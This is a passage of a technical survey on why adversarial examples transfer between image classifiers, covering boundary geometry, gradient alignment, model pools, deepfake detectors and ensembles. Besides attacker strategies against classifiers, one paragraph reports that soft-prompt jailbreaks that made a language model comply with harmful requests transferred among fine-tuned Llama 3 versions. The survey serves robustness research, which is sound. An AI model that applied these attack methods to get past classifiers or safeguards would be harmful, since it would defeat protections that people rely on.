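*F* is 10 if ten units share the activity equally and 1 if one unit has all of it. If adversarial examples come from superposition, adversarial training should lower *F*. It did for small networks and hard tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. But *F* as much as doubled with only two classes, and wide networks gained features even with ten. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

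A network can therefore become more robust while this measure of superposition rises. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that superposition is the main cause, though less so with the weaker claim that it is one of several. Neither estimate is very reliable. Sparse autoencoders give different counts with different settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using theirs only for comparisons. A count also doesn't measure how the features lie relative to one another, which mattered more than their number in the experiments of Stevinson and colleagues.

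### From toy bottlenecks to full-size networks

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. This let them read the overlap between classes directly from the weights. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly it pushed towards each class with what the overlaps predicted, leaving out the original class and the class the attack produced. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar overlaps (correlations of 0.80 or more), and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, lay close together. If overlaps help to cause transfer in these networks, retraining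 with a new seed would do little to prevent it.

The two-dimensional network had a clean accuracy of only 58.7%, which is too low for practical use. Strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect without any inserted layer. As the effective dimension of the last layer fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The weak correlations are as informative as the strong ones. Giving every class its own dimension made attacks impossible in the synthetic task but not in the transformers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat at every width of the narrow layer. Overlap between classes therefore can't be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are so easy to fool, since ten classes fit easily into a layer with hundreds of units. Features in earlier layers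 may overlap much more, but nobody has yet traced an attack on a full-size network through them. Superposition is a more plausible explanation for ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-18, which reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions and so cannot keep them all at right angles.

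## Measurements of how closely two models' boundaries agree

Two networks can each have a boundary very close to the same photograph and still have no adversarial example in common, because the nearest points on the two boundaries may lie in different directions. Relying on the same non-robust features could make those directions coincide. A more direct way to find out is to measure where the boundaries of two trained models lie.

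Suppose that both boundaries are flat near the image and that an attacker moves the image straight towards the source's boundary. Let *m* be the target's margin and θ the angle between the attacker's direction and the shortest path to the target's boundary. The image then crosses the target's boundary after a distance of

$$\frac{m}{\cos\theta}$$

In *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the two models' directions were unrelated, the attacker would have to move the image about 55 times the target's margin to cross the target's boundary, and half of the time the image would be moving away from it. Yet Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples fooled a network 43% of the time even though it was trained on none of the source's training images. Either the directions agree far better than chance,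 or the attacks are long enough to make up for poor agreement.

### How many directions lead to an error

Two networks are more likely to share a dangerous direction if each has many of them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another would fool a network on the same MNIST digit. Their method treats the loss as linear near the digit, with gradient **g**. The largest number of orthogonal unit vectors **r** that all satisfy **g**·**r** ≥ α‖**g**‖ is

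$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, n\right\}$$

These vectors point in different directions around the gradient. When *k* is as large as possible, each must be about √*k* times as long as a perturbation along the gradient to raise the loss by the same amount. An attacker allowed perturbations five times as long as the margin can therefore find 25 orthogonal adversarial perturbations, even if the boundary is flat.

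With an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per digit for a shallow, fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable digits. On average, 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by these directions fooled the shallow network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%.

Two convolutional networks had much less in common. On average, the method found 15.18 directions on the source, and only 2.24 of them transferred. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The difference probably arises because the method maximizes the number of directions, so each one barely crosses the source's boundary, while a mixture of them points more directly at the boundary.

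The budget is large, since a change of length 5 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels moves each of them by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of directions found also depends on the search method. An alternative method that stays inside the region where the network is exactly linear found an average of only 2.58 directions per digit, of which 0.45 transferred.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports similar searches around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with up to 50 orthogonal directions for each. For the ordinarily trained network, the changes were still not noticeable at the fiftieth direction, and the search stopped there because of computing time, not because it had run out of directions. Each search covered only one network, so the results don't show how many of these directions a second network would share.

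### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the boundaries' positions along chosen lines. For a direction **d** of length 1, the minimum distance is how far an input *x* has to move along **d** before model *f* changes its answer:

$$\text{min}_d(f, x) = \min\{t > 0 : f(x + t\,\mathbf{d}) \neq f(x)\}$$

The inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' boundaries along the same line:

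$$\text{inter}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = |\,\text{min}_d(f_1, x) - \text{min}_d(f_2, x)\,|$$

The measurements used three kinds of direction. One led to an adversarial example for the first model, one to the nearest test image of another class, and one to a random point that the first model put in another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin) and a neural network.

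For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary, in all three kinds of direction. For two neural networks on MNIST, that distance averaged 1.64 in the adversarial direction and the gap averaged 0.32, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries. An early form of adversarial training hardly moved the target's boundary. The gap grew to 0.63, which puts the second boundary at a distance of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, still less than half the length of the perturbation.

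Attacks made on the SVM were an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their SVM uses a separate classifier for each digit, trained against all the others, which changes the attacker's problem.

The margins explain much of the earlier count of directions. A flat boundary at a distance of 1.64 allows nine orthogonal perturbations of length 5, and a count of 44 would require a margin of about 0.75. But the count grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a few digits with very small margins can raise the average a lot, since a margin of 0.35 allows about 200 directions.

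A gap of 0.32 matters a great deal to an attacker who stops at the source's boundary. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 MNIST digits with an attack that stays very close to the boundary. They tested these examples on 100 other networks with the source's architecture and training data but different random starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the figure was 36%.

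On MNIST, whether an example transferred depended far more on the digit than on the perturbation. The transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.02 among perturbations of the same digit and 0.18 across all perturbations. Some digits apparently lie close to every network's boundary, so an attacker can use them to fool many networks without finding an especially good direction.

### A perturbation computed from the data alone

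Accurate models may agree about some directions simply because the data make those directions hard to ignore. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that uses no source model. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, let **δ** be half the difference between their average images:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{+1}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\right)$$

The attacker shifts every image in one class by the same distance along **δ**, and every image in the other class by that distance in the opposite direction, so that each image moves towards the other class's average. The experiment used four kinds of model trained to tell 3s from 7s, and a shift of L2 length 4.

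| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved a condition under which such a shift must fool a model at least some of the time. Most classifiers turn the image into a list of features and then apply a linear rule to them. The condition requires the linear rule to point roughly along the difference between the two classes' average features, which it did in every accurate model they trained. The feature step must also turn the shift in the image into a shift along that difference, without adding much in other directions. The first three models met the condition. The convolutional network did not, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

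The shift leaves a faint "ghost" of the other digit on some images, but the same idea also worked on non-visual data. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by features that are either present or absent, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a stronger result for linear classifiers. Take any set of training points that a plane can separate. Among all separating planes, one has the widest margin γ*, and its unit normal vector **w*** is a weighted sum of the training points nearest to it:

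$$\mathbf{w}^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

Now let another plane with unit normal **w** and offset *b* separate the same points with a smaller margin γ. Because the α*ᵢyᵢ* add up to zero, one can add *b* inside the sum without changing it:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{w}^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i + b) \;\geq\; \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i$$

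The right-hand side is positive, so moving far enough along **w*** fools every linear classifier that separates the data. The sum of the α*ᵢ is 1/γ*, so the cosine between the two normals is at least γ/γ*. Two planes with nearly the widest possible margin must therefore be nearly parallel. But planes with tiny margins, such as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, can have normals almost perpendicular to **w***, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that a small change in that direction is enough.

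Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, a single direction fools both classifiers on most of the training data. They also prove a version for a restricted kind of two-layer network. Not every direction transfers, because an attack perpendicular to one classifier's boundary may run parallel to another's and never cross it.

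### Two accurate models that share no attack

Two accurate but fragile models do not always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues hypothesize that they always do, as these results could suggest, and then build a dataset that refutes the hypothesis.

One experiment started with a linear and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. Gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Two pixels in the centre of every image were then altered, with negative values allowed, so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels reveals the class perfectly, but neither pixel does so alone. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, which no linear model can use.

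After retraining, the linear model ignored the centre pair of pixels and the quadratic model relied on it. Both were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing signs in that pair fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Attacks therefore transfer only if the two models use some of the same evidence, even when both models are accurate and easy to fool.

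The two models in the example resist transferred attacks, but an attacker who knows both can still fool the whole committee by applying both changes to the same image. If the changes have L2 lengths *a* and *b* and are at right angles, the combined change has length √(*a*² + *b*²), which is at most about 1.41 times the longer one. If the changes affect different pixels, the combined change's L∞ size is only that of the larger change.

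Tramèr and colleagues constructed this pattern and left open whether any real dataset has a similar one.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients, similar boundaries

Most measurements so far come from small models and handwritten digits, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images that all five classified correctly, they computed the gradient of each network's loss and the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. The average cosine for a pair of networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the directions in which their losses rise fastest were almost at right angles.

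Adversarial examples made with large changes on one network still fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. When two networks both misclassified an adversarial image made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although there were 999 possible wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues then drew the five decision boundaries in a two-dimensional slice through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The region labelled "anemone fish" had a similar outline in all five networks. In each network it was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even in the networks whose own gradients pointed elsewhere. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for three of the networks.

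The two findings are compatible because a gradient gives only the steepest direction at one point, and a boundary can also be close in many other directions. A cosine of 0.02 is also small but not negligible. It is about eight times the typical cosine between random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which is about 0.0026.

Transfer also depends on the size of the change. Liu and colleagues report a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the scale from 0 to 255, nearly three times the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. This corresponds to an L2 length of about 35. At a cosine of 0.02, a change that long moves the image by 0.7 in the target's steepest direction, while the nearest error that Ford and colleagues found for their panda image was only 0.024 away. The calculation is rough because losses are far from linear over a distance of 35, but it shows that a large change can transfer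 without well-aligned gradients. Changes with a root-mean-square size below 2 transferred poorly. In the slice, VGG-16 had a small region of wrong answers near the photograph that the other four networks lacked, which would explain why some small attacks on it fail on other networks.

Another part of the answer is that gradients are noisy. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged a source model's gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine with the target model's gradient than the raw one did, and the cosine rose as they added more copies. They then split a ResNet's raw gradient into a part along the averaged gradient and a perpendicular remainder. For the image they show, a small change in either direction fooled the ResNet. DenseNet-121, which has a different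 architecture, was fooled by a change along the averaged gradient but not by even a large change along the remainder.

The raw gradient thus seems to mix a direction that the two networks share with irregularities specific to one of them. Attacks that followed the averaged gradient transferred much better with the same limit on perturbation size and number of gradient computations. The success rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 rose from 50.1% to 80.6%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the networks stayed the same and only the direction of the attack changed.

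Attacking several networks at once is another way to find shared directions. When Liu and colleagues optimised images against four of their five networks together, the fifth classified at most 6% of them correctly, although the changes were smaller than in the single-source attacks. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, succeeded on an unseen network at most 4% of the time when made on one network, and 11% to 46% of the time when made on four with larger changes. They also sent targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier they knew nothing about. It gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks.

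*FlyHack* (2026), which compares networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks, also reports low gradient similarity together with frequent transfer among the convolutional networks. The gradients of same-sized convolutional networks trained from different random starts had an average cosine similarity of −0.08. Attacks transferred between them 29% of the time when they were just large enough to fool the source network, and 50% of the time at a fixed, larger perturbation budget. These averages come from only three pairs of networks.

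Allowing large changes to an image can also make models' boundaries look more alike than they are. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a change of 16/255 may damage an image's content enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness, so their main tests use 4/255. Even the larger change doesn't guarantee transfer. Simple PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 fooled three classifiers with newer architectures only 6.2% of the time at 16/255 and 2.8% at 4/255. General damage to the image also can't explain why Wu and colleagues' DenseNet-121 withstood a large change in one direction but not a small one in another.

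### The objection from asymmetry

Wu and colleagues object to the whole idea that similar boundaries cause transfer. Similarity is symmetric: if A's boundary resembles B's, then B's resembles A's to the same degree. Transfer often is not. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 15/255 and five gradient steps and obtained these success rates:

| Pair of networks | Attacks made on the first fool the second | Attacks made on the second fool the first |
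|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-101 and VGG-16 | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

The rates are nearly symmetric within an architecture and very uneven between VGG networks and the others.

The objection is right about similarity in general, but boundaries can still explain one-way transfer. Suppose two models have parallel boundaries on the same side of an image, A's at a distance of 1 and B's at 2. The smallest change that fools B also fools A, but the smallest change that fools A doesn't fool B. Transfer therefore works only one way, even though the boundaries are parallel. With a budget of 3, an attack on either model can move the image far enough to cross both boundaries, so transfer works both ways.

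Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a general version of this point. If the target's loss is close to linear, an attack of L2 length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\|\mathbf{g}_t\|\cos\theta$$

where **g**ₜ is the target's gradient and θ the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, but the gradient's length belongs to the target alone. A model with large gradients is easy to fool from anywhere. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) contains a similar argument that models with gradients of very different sizes must transfer unequally.

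An experiment by Katzir and Elovici shows how much the target's own fragility can matter. Their MNIST adversarial examples fooled only 8% of networks that differed from the source only in their starting weights, but 74% of random forests. Random forests are collections of decision trees and work quite differently from neural networks, so overall resemblance to the source can't explain this result.

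Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the source model's loss varies with its training data. If the loss changes a lot when the model is retrained on a new sample, an attack made on it may exploit a quirk that no other model has. This resembles Wu and colleagues' finding about noisy gradients. Both factors could affect the results in the table. Attacks made on ResNets fooled DenseNet-121 nearly half of the time, so it isn't an especially hard target. VGG-13 may be easy to fool and poorly aligned with the other networks, or its gradients may contain more noise. Averaging the gradients raised the success rate of a longer version of VGG-13's attack on DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%.

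Tramèr and colleagues' inter-boundary distance isn't symmetric either, because it is measured along a direction that comes from an attack on the first model. Wu and colleagues' objection therefore applies much less to this measurement than to the loose claim that two models have similar boundaries.

### Whether aligned boundaries explain transfer

Katzir and Elovici claim that the positions of the two boundaries alone determine whether an example transfers. Their short proof says that an altered image fools the target exactly when it and the original lie on different sides of one of the target's boundaries. This follows from the definition of a decision boundary, so it holds for any two classifiers, including the pair in the XOR example. The gap of 0.32 in the adversarial direction is also close to a restatement of the fact that a slightly longer attack transfers, since such an attack crosses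 the target's boundary, which lies just beyond the source's in that direction.

Some of the measurements do show more than that. The boundaries were also close in directions that no attacker had chosen, such as the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, though the definition doesn't require this. The class-mean shift predicts a shared weakness from the data alone. Averaging the source's gradient improves transfer, as it should if the networks share a smooth overall shape and differ in fine detail. Aligned boundaries also explain why attacks that go well past the source's boundary transfer much better than attacks that stop at it.

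Two models' boundaries could lie close together because the networks learned the same non-robust features, because both follow the difference between the class averages, or because their training has the same biases. Measuring one pair of boundaries cannot separate these causes, but comparing many pairs that differ in architecture, training data or random starting weights can. The cause matters for an ensemble because its members might share far fewer attacks if they used different evidence, like the two models in the XOR example. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites several later studies that attribute failed transfer to mismatched internal geometry or to features that only one of the models uses.

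## Experiments on which pairs of models share adversarial examples

One way to find out why two models share adversarial examples is to vary one thing about the pair, such as the random seed or the training data, and measure how often attacks on one model fool the other. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with pools of up to 60 models. Their success rates are easy to misread because they depend on the attack at least as much as on the two models.

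### Networks that differ only inside

Two networks can give the same answers while their internal activity looks completely different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* contains a short proof that this kind of difference offers no protection against altered inputs. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal values φ(*x*) and computes its score with weights **w**:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

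A second network has the internal values *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ**w**, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

The networks give the same score for every input, so any altered image that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker could add a perturbation **δ** to the internal values of both networks, the first network's score would change by **w**·**δ** and the second's by **w**·(*Q***δ**). If *Q* is a random rotation and **δ** is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*H*, where *H* is the number of internal values. For *H* = 512, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so the attack typically changes the second network's score by only a few per cent as much as the first's, and half of the time in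 the wrong direction.

The researchers tested whether adversarial perturbations transfer between ten ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make one network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked on the other networks about as often as on the source network, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to the activity of a layer inside the network rarely transferred, except sometimes at the first layer. The smallest limit they set on pixel changes was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so smaller changes may transfer less well between seeds.

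Language models gave similar results. A soft prompt is a list of learned vectors that an attacker feeds into a model ahead of the text, so it attacks the model's internal representation. Soft prompts that made one model comply with harmful requests were almost always ineffective on independently developed models, but they transferred among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model, most of them fine-tuned on one of three datasets. Given the same text, the internal activations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Attacks written as ordinary text could also transfer between models that accept both images and text, although success rates on models not used to create the attack ranged from 0% to 100%.

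An attacker trying to fool an ensemble of image classifiers usually controls only the image. Differences in the classifiers' internal activity therefore matter only if they lead to different answers on altered images. Measuring that activity alone cannot show that the classifiers make independent errors.

### One pair of models, many success rates

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a maximum perturbation of 16/255. They made most of the adversarial examples on the same ResNet-50. Every attack below fooled that network more than 99% of the time.

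| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Fools VGG-16 | Fools Inception-v3 | Fools a vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated gradient-sign steps) | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (the same, with momentum) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MEF (seeks points where the loss stays high all around) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS (uses gradients from many random transformations) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

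The models are the same in every row, so the 7.5% does not measure how many errors ResNet-50 and the transformer share. I-FGSM follows the source model's gradient into errors specific to that network, while the later attacks average out such errors, much as Wu and colleagues' attack did. The transformer seems about five times as safe as VGG-16 under I-FGSM, but it is hardly any safer under OPS. Some of OPS's success could come from general damage to the image, since 16/255 is twice the usual perturbation budget.

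Attacking several source models together also makes adversarial examples transfer more often. MI-FGSM fooled the transformer 32.2% of the time when Wang and colleagues ran it on four convolutional networks at once, up from 14.5% with ResNet-50 alone.

These rates count any wrong label as a success, but an attack defeats a unanimity rule only if every model gives the same wrong label. Targeted attacks are therefore a better guide to the risk for a committee that requires unanimity, and they transfer much less well. OPS made the transformer predict a chosen wrong class only 13.0% of the time, even with 300 steps instead of 10. The best targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded 41.5% of the time.

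The benchmark's success rate also includes images that the target misclassifies without any attack. This matters most for defended models. Against the adversarially trained network in the benchmark, every untargeted attack has a success rate of at least 38.4%, and most are close to 40%. The attack that scored 38.4% fooled another defended model only 1.4% of the time, so it was weak, and most of the 38.4% is probably ordinary error. A fairer measure would count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

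### Backbone, pretraining and training data

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses this fairer measure on 60 networks trained to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones. The networks cover every combination of six backbones (the underlying network designs, three convolutional and three transformers), two pretraining datasets (ImageNet and a face-recognition dataset) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one type of fake, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four types.

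They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each source detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested whether the other 59 detectors would also classify them as real. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack, CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. CW-EOT also pushes the image past the source detector's threshold by a set margin. On average, each attack fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time.

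Averaging over all pairs with the same backbone would mix the backbone's effect with other influences, so Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that were alike in other respects. To estimate the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both source and target, then subtracted the average success rate between different backbones from the rate between identical ones.

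| What source and target share | Rise in success, AutoAttack | Rise in success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

All eight effects are statistically significant and large compared with the average success rates between detectors, which were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

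The order depends on the attack. A plausible reason is that AutoAttack only has to fool the source model, so it can exploit details of that model's architecture. The random transformations in CW-EOT may remove many of those details and leave patterns that come from the data. Mamede and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not measure gradients or internal representations.

The backbone effect isn't purely about architecture, because in 40 of the 90 comparisons behind that row the detectors also had the same pretraining and so started from the same pretrained weights. The pretraining effect is less open to this objection, because in 750 of its 870 comparisons the detectors had different backbones and so shared only the pretraining data, not the weights. This supports the idea that networks pick up shared weaknesses from data, although the two pretraining groups also differed in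 their training settings.

The study may underestimate the effect of training data, because all 60 detectors were trained on the same real photographs and only the fakes varied. It can't show the effect of random seeds, because each combination was trained only once.

### Attacks made on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that the few errors that remain tend to be shared with other models. They assembled 36 ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and of eight mostly larger ones as targets, with 2,000 images and perturbations of at most 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images.

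| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets (78.3% accurate on clean images) | Adversarially trained targets (64.3% accurate on clean images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, but the adversarially trained targets were also less accurate on clean inputs. Attacks made on adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups of targets, 52 percentage points for the ordinary ones and 51 for the adversarially trained ones. The kind of source made a larger difference, as attacks made on ordinary networks lowered the adversarially trained targets' accuracy by only 16 points.

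The choice of source model can matter more than a shared architecture. An ordinary large vision transformer was 33.9% accurate on adversarial examples made using an ordinary small transformer, but only 29.7% accurate on those made using an adversarially trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

The "robust" networks in this experiment were trained to resist changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer tests. Even at 5/255, a direct attack reduced all 36 adversarially trained networks to below 13% accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks able to withstand a given budget would share many errors within it.

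Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the image features the networks use. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced an adversarially trained DenseNet were on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary DenseNet relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the ostrich's shape should affect any network that recognises ostriches by shape. This explanation agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust features, but a few pictures are weak evidence for it. The less curved boundary that adversarial training produces could also contribute, since Wu and colleagues found that attacks made with smoother gradients transferred better.

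An adversarially trained model added to an ensemble of ordinary ones resists attacks made on the other members. But an attacker who can inspect the whole ensemble can craft adversarial images against it, and those images often fool the ordinary models too.

### Which differences reduce transfer most

These studies used different tasks, budgets and measures of success, so their numbers cannot go on one scale. They still support a rough order.

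Changing the random seed seems to reduce transfer least. The large perturbations in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* worked almost as well on reseeded networks as on the source. Even Katzir and Elovici's minimal changes to CIFAR-10 images fooled 36% of reseeded networks. Using new training data for the same task reduces transfer more, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the deepfake study, it was six times as large under one attack as under the other.

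Among ordinary models, changing the backbone or the pretraining does the most to reduce shared adversarial examples. Changing the pretraining is more dependable, because it had the largest or second-largest effect under both attacks. A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect has good reason to change both. Moving from a convolutional network to a transformer adds only a few points beyond changing the backbone, and the strongest attacks in the ImageNet benchmark nearly erased the difference.

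Adversarial training doesn't fit into this order because its protection depends on which models the attacker can use to make examples. It protects strongly against examples made on ordinary models, but very little against examples made on other adversarially trained models.

These success rates don't show why two models share adversarial examples. Shared pretraining might give the models the same non-robust features or just similarly thin margins around the same images, and either would raise the success rate. To distinguish these explanations, we would need experiments like Nakkiran's, which change the perturbation and keep the models fixed.

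A low transfer rate is also weak evidence that two models share few errors. The rate counts only the errors found by attacking one model, and an attacker who can inspect both models may find others, as in Tramèr and colleagues' example with the two altered pixels.

### Whether an attacker can rely on transfer

Katzir and Elovici argue that even the black-box threat is exaggerated. Earlier studies reported what share of examples transfers, but an attacker with one attempt needs to know whether a particular example will work. Their example is a person trying to walk through an airport without being recognised by its cameras. Even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable, because failure could mean arrest.

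Katzir and Elovici tested how predictable transfer is by training two CIFAR-10 source networks that differed only in their starting weights and running matching attacks on both. The two sets of examples had the same result on the target networks 80% of the time, but most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%. On MNIST, examples that fooled many neural networks did not reliably fool many random forests (the correlation was 0.24). Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who must not fail can hardly use transfer.

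Some of Katzir and Elovici's own figures suggest that attackers can predict which examples will transfer. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they tested each example on 100 target networks, and the share it fooled had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.48, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all of the targets or hardly any. An attacker who knew the architecture and training data could train a few dozen networks, try each example on them, and keep only the examples that fooled nearly all of them. Those examples wouldn't be certain to fool the target, and the method would work less well against an unknown architecture, but it would be much better than guessing. Attackers who are allowed to change the image more also have no reason to stop at the source network's decision boundary,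 as Katzir and Elovici's examples do.

Their argument also assumes that a failed attack has serious consequences for the attacker. Someone who uploads a deepfake to a website can often try again with another version. To estimate how often such an attacker might succeed, Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as successful if any version of it fooled the target. A single source chosen at random did poorly, with average success rates of 7.2% and 19.5%. When both attacks were used to make versions on all 59 other detectors, at least one version fooled the target for 96.4% of the fakes.

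A stricter test left out every source that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's fakes. At least one version still succeeded for 64.5% of the fakes. An attacker would have 60 or 80 versions of each image to try, depending on the target, so a website that limits repeated attempts would be much safer than that figure suggests. The remaining sources could also share the target's pretraining, and the study does not report how far the rate would fall if sources that shared it were excluded.

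Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that a company measuring its own risk can't test every possible source model. They propose testing some that resemble the target and some that don't, then estimating the overall risk by regression. They measure resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares which inputs two networks represent as similar. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, and Cox and Bunzel suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar.

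The proposal includes no new experiments, and it is doubtful that CKA can predict which models share adversarial examples. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the study on which the proposal builds, found that DenseNets have unusually low CKA scores with other kinds of network. A company that trusted these scores would expect little danger from attacks made on a DenseNet. Yet in tests by Awad and colleagues, attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-152 from 72.8% to 17.3%.

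Using a mix of source models is still sensible, because the deepfake results show how much a test with only one can miss. The company could make adversarial versions of each test image on many different models, including adversarially trained ones, and count the image as vulnerable if any version fools the target.

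## What mathematics says a committee of independent models gains

Suppose that nine models sort photographs into cats and dogs, that each is wrong 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least five of them err on the same photograph, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,9-j} \approx 0.0009$$

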